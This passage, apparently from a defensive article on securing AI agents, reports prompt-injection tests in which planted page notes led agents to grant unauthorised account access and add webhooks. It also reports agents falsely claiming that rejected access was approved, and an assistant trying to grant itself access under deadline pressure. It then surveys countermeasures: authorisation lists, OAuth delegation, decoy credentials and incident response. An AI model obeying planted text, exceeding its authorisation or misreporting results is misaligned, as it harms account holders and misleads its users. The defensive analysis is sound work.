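| Harmless note instead | 92 | The agent never sent a request |
| Planted note, with an instruction to the model | 10 | Unauthorised access completed in 7 |
| Planted note, with a check at the service | 70 | The agent sent a request in all 70, and the service rejected every one |
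| User's task named the access, with the same check | 73 | Authorised access completed in all 73 |

The 73 undefended attacks consisted of 53 access grants and 20 webhooks. The agent granted access in all 53 cases even though the approval page displayed a code containing the word "privileged" and one version of the page had a message asking the reader to review the request first.

The instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5 was that only the user's task, not text on a page, could authorise access. It appeared much more effective on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. But the code of those pages labelled the planted note as untrusted, and the wording of the approval was easier to recognise. Real attackers won't label their text, so testing on labelled pages can make an instruction look safer than it is.

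Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of exactly what the task authorises. For an access grant, the list contains the program and the account, and for a webhook it contains the address. A summary task authorises no access, so its list is empty. The service rejects any request that isn't on the list. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and a planted note that changes what the agent asks for can't change the list.

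The list has to name the account as well as the program. In a further test, the user authorised a program to access one account, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs. If the list had named only the program, the service would have accepted Claude's requests.

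Rejection didn't end the attacks, though. The agents sent 103 requests over the 70 runs. In 49 of the 53 blocked attempts to approve a program, the agent used its final message to tell the user to approve the access as a next step. In two other messages, the agent claimed that the access had been approved. The service therefore needs to tell the user directly what it rejected and why. A rejection would also be a useful alarm, because it means the agent tried to give someone access the user hadn't authorised.

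### Who would supply the list?

The 70 rejections are less impressive than they sound, because the attack tasks authorised nothing and a correctly written check had to reject every request. The experiment does show that the agents tried to get unauthorised access, and that the check didn't block access the task named.

The test was also small, with one planted note per scenario and only 5 to 10 runs for each combination of model and condition. Hossen ran the service himself, and it required no login or second confirmation. On the labelled pages, an earlier OpenAI model approved access in 4 of 10 attacks, and in none of 10 when the note was less direct. The 73 out of 73 result is therefore not a general success rate for this kind of attack.

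Producing the list would be the hard part in practice. Hossen either wrote it by hand or used a program that recognised two fixed forms of request, but people phrase their tasks less predictably. A language model could translate them but would make mistakes, as models do when they write permission rules. A form where the user picks the program and account would be more reliable but take more work.

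The list also has to reach the service by a route that web pages can't influence, and the service needs a way to identify sessions controlled by an agent. A company that runs an agent on its own applications can arrange both. Ruth would need her agent's developer and her accounting service to cooperate. For webhooks, her browser could make the comparison instead, because the outgoing request contains the whole address.

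A strict check would also inconvenience her during the card reader setup. If she told the agent to follow the guide, the service would reject even a genuine webhook until she gave the instruction again with the webhook's address in it. She would then have to decide whether the address was genuine.

### Telling the agent from its user

Many services record an agent's request as if the user had made it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls the result a "black hole for accountability and forensics". The first step in fixing this is to give the agent its own identity, linked to a developer or company that can be held responsible. Automatic registration isn't enough because, according to the paper, a service that lets any program register itself ends up with many anonymous ones.

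The agent's credentials can then name both parties. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving outside programs limited access to an account, and an extension to it, Token Exchange, makes this possible. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, distinguish impersonation, where the service can't tell the program from the user, from delegation, where the program acts for the user under its own name. Delegation would work like this for Ruth:

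1. Her agent's software sends one token that represents Ruth and another that represents the agent to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the agent may act for her.
3. It issues a new token that names Ruth as the account holder and the agent as the party acting.
4. The accounting service reads both names and can record them in its log.

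The standard lets the server decide whether to name both parties. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing standards contain the necessary components but no consistent way to describe an agent across different kinds of token. It proposes a fix, which was still a draft in April 2026.

Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, narrows what a token permits. An ordinary OAuth token has a broad scope, such as read access to a profile, but in an example from Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *RFC 9396*, a token can permit only a transfer of €45 to one merchant. The server shows these details to the user, and the service that carries out the payment enforces them. A signed confirmation records a user's answer to one question, whereas these details limit the access itself. A hijacked agent with such a token couldn't pay someone else or open the invoice settings.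 However, each service defines its own details, and the standard has no general method for checking whether a new request goes beyond an earlier one.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala combines the two extensions. His team was testing an assistant that filed requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself, even though no attacker was involved. In the design Vuppala recommends, the agent may file one request for one dashboard, and a separate service grants access. The application identifies the agent, blocks its attempt to change permissions, and logs the blocked attempt where the agent can't edit it.

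None of this helps much when a browser agent sends Ruth's own cookie. *Mind the Web* proposes marking the actions an agent performs, and *Provable Authority* describes a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants. Both approaches require the agent's developer to cooperate.

An agent's identity can't show whether the user wanted an action, because a hijacked agent presents the same valid identity as it did before the attack. But a separate identity lets the service apply stricter rules to agents and cut one off without locking out its user.

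### Tying credentials to a key

Many tokens can be used by anyone who holds them. A service can prevent this by tying the token to a secret key that stays with the program. The program signs each request with the key, and the service rejects a copied token that arrives without a valid signature. The OAuth version is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, and McGuinness lists it among the existing building blocks.

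Chrome can tie cookies to the user's computer, so that a stolen cookie soon stops working. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) explain that the browser creates a key that nobody can export from the computer's security hardware. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if Chrome proves that it still has the key. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft but give no figures. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the feature has been on by default for business users of Chrome on Windows since May 2026, though each website also has to support it.

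This protects only against leaks. An agent working in Ruth's own browser can use the key, so every check succeeds even when the agent is doing what the attacker wants.

### Keeping secrets from the model

An agent can't reveal a password it has never received. If it has the user's password, an attacker can make a login look like a necessary step in the task and get the agent to type the password into a fake page. *LoginTrap* (2026) studies this attack. The agent has to judge whether the task requires a login, and it can get this wrong.

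A password manager can take over the login. 1Password describes how it does this for Claude:

1. Claude names the site it wants to sign in to and may give a reason. 1Password treats both as unverified claims.
2. The 1Password app asks the user, who chooses which login to release or refuses.
3. 1Password fills in the login only if the page matches a website saved with it. Claude stops reading the page in the meantime.
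4. 1Password submits the form. If that fails, it clears the password from the page before Claude looks again.

The matching in the third step helps against phishing, because a fake bank page has the wrong address however convincing it looks. 1Password prompts the user again for each new agent session and discards the released logins when the session ends, or after nine hours at most. It also records each release in the account's history, which the user can check after an incident.

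9to5Google reports that Chrome asks the user before its agent signs in with Google's password manager, and that the model can't directly access the stored passwords. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how some agent software removes or replaces secrets before text reaches the model's provider.

Without such a tool, the user can take over the browser and type the password. OpenAI recommends this for sensitive information and suggests logging out when the agent has finished. Logging out matters because takeover hides the password but leaves the agent signed in. 1Password likewise says its guarantees don't cover what the agent does once it has signed in. Neither method would have protected Ruth's invoice settings, because her browser was already signed in.

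### Looking for unusual behaviour

A service or a company's security team can compare an agent's actions with a baseline of its normal behaviour. If Ruth's agent opens supplier pages every day but has never touched her invoice settings, its first visit there would stand out, and so would the card reader setup.

Software designed to monitor people may misjudge agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. A coding agent that runs many processes at once can look like an intruder to an older monitoring system, even one that is working correctly. The guidance recommends starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of each agent's activity as a baseline before adjusting the rules. But the agents keep running during those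 30 days, and if somebody hijacks one, the baseline may include the attack as normal activity.

A baseline is also poor at catching attacks that resemble the task. An agent that buys coffee every week won't look unusual when it buys the attacker's brand.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose agents take a million actions and ten are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

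| | Malicious actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 999,990 |
| Share that sets off an alert | 90% | 0.1% |
| Alerts | 9 | About 1,000 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts are real attacks. If each alert takes five minutes to check, a security team spends about 84 hours finding those nine. The people checking would probably get as tired as users who answer an agent's permission requests.

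Catching every attack would add only one real alert. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, since 9 of about 109 alerts would then be real.

These invented rates are better than some measured ones. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested a detector that checks inside a model for signs that the model is about to reveal a credential. In the laboratory, it separated attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but it raised false alarms on 1.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million actions would produce about 15,000 false alarms, and at best one alert in 1,500 would be real.

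Watching fewer actions helps. Suppose 5,000 of the million actions create lasting access for someone, and five of these are malicious. If the original detector watched only these 5,000, it would raise about five false alarms and catch four or five attacks, so nearly half its alerts would be real. It would miss the five attacks among the remaining actions, which might have to be caught some other way.

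The response to an alert should also depend on how likely the alert is to be false. Pausing an agent for a few minutes is reasonable even if most alerts are false, but locking Ruth out of her accounts a hundred times for each real attack is not.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use it should indicate misuse. Security teams used decoys against human intruders long before AI agents existed. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea through fake accounts, files and database records to decoy passwords that raise an alarm when a thief tries them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives an agent fake tools that no normal task needs, and claims that any use of one confirms an injection with 100% precision.

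A decoy key can still produce false alarms, because an agent may try whatever looks useful. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a test of a legitimate agent that had not been hijacked. The agent already had the correct key, but it chose a decoy that looked like a leaked key and lost its access.

His main experiment gave a small model the job of stealing records from a mock service, with 20 sessions in each condition:

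| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposed key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy in place of the exposed key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft, and the decoy made the attempt detectable. The decoy's position also mattered. In earlier single runs, a larger model used a real exposed key instead of the decoys placed beside it. The models here were attackers from the start, not hijacked agents, and both were far smaller than commercial models, so the 19 out of 20 result may not apply to hijacked commercial agents.

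Chauhan and Revankar put decoys in the text the model reads and keep the real credentials in the software that runs its tools. An attacker who gets the agent to reveal what it can see then receives only decoys. If some real credentials are visible too, the chance of detecting a theft depends on how many there are of each. With m real credentials, k decoys and a probability b that the detector misses a leaked decoy, the chance is:

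k / (m + k) × (1 − b)

With one real credential, four decoys and a 5% miss rate, this gives 76%. The formula assumes the thief takes one credential at random. If a label such as "accounting password" reveals the real one, the decoys lose most of their value. They also don't help when an agent misuses a live session, since the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential.

### Alerts about new access

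Someone like Ruth rarely gives a new program access to her accounts, forwards her mail elsewhere, or adds a webhook, account user or recovery address. An alert for each such change would take little of her time and could reveal an attack that otherwise looks normal.

A useful alert would show who gets access to what, whether an agent made the change, and how to cancel it. A generic message like "Your settings have changed" isn't enough. Like other service alerts, it should go to a device the agent can't reach.

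Hossen tested whether a service could reject these changes but didn't test how people respond to alerts about them. The HAT-Lab results suggest that many users would dismiss even a clear alert. Unless the service delays the change, some data may already have been sent by the time the user reads the alert.

### What to do after an attack

The order of the response steps matters because a hijacked agent can undo the user's work. If the agent still has access to the mailbox, it may read a password reset code as soon as the code arrives.

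1. **Stop the agent.** The user should cut off its access through the software instead of typing an instruction. It's worth keeping the log and the page it was reading, but the agent shouldn't open that page again. If money has moved, the user should call the bank immediately.
2. **Revoke grants and tokens.** This includes the agent's own access and any access it gave to others. The user should do this in the settings of each affected service.
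3. **End all sessions.** Many services have an option to sign out on every device. Stolen cookies can keep working even after someone removes the malware that took them, as Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* explains.
4. **Replace exposed secrets.** The user should change passwords, keys and recovery codes that the agent could have read, working in a browser it can't use.
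5. **Inspect lasting changes.** Forwarding rules, webhooks, recovery addresses, payees and account users can all keep an attack going. The agent's saved memory may also contain planted instructions.

Help Net Security's summary recommends that companies revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, disable the agent's tools and restrict its access to data at the same time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* adds that a company retiring a compromised agent should remove the agent's identity from every connected system, because the agent could still get new credentials if the company only revoked its current ones.

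Many people's first reaction is to change their password, but this may not remove the attacker:

| What the attacker has | Does a new password remove it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| A copied password | Yes, for new sign-ins | Changing it everywhere the user has used it |
| A copied session cookie | Only if the service also ends existing sessions | Signing out on every device |
| An access token or grant | Not necessarily | Revoking the grant |
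| A forwarding rule or webhook | Usually not | Deleting it |
| Planted text the agent may read again | No | Keeping the agent away from it and clearing its memory |

Revoking one token may not be enough either. Jones and colleagues note that when a program exchanges one token for another, the standard creates no close link between the two, so cancelling the original doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. A program may also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens and can outlast the credential it came from. It's therefore worth checking a day or two later that the program has lost access.

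Ruth's attacker never had her password, so changing it would not stop copies of her invoices from going to the attacker. She has to restore the old address, then check the log for what else the agent did and the accounting service's records for which invoices were already copied to the attacker. She can then warn the customers whose details were in them.
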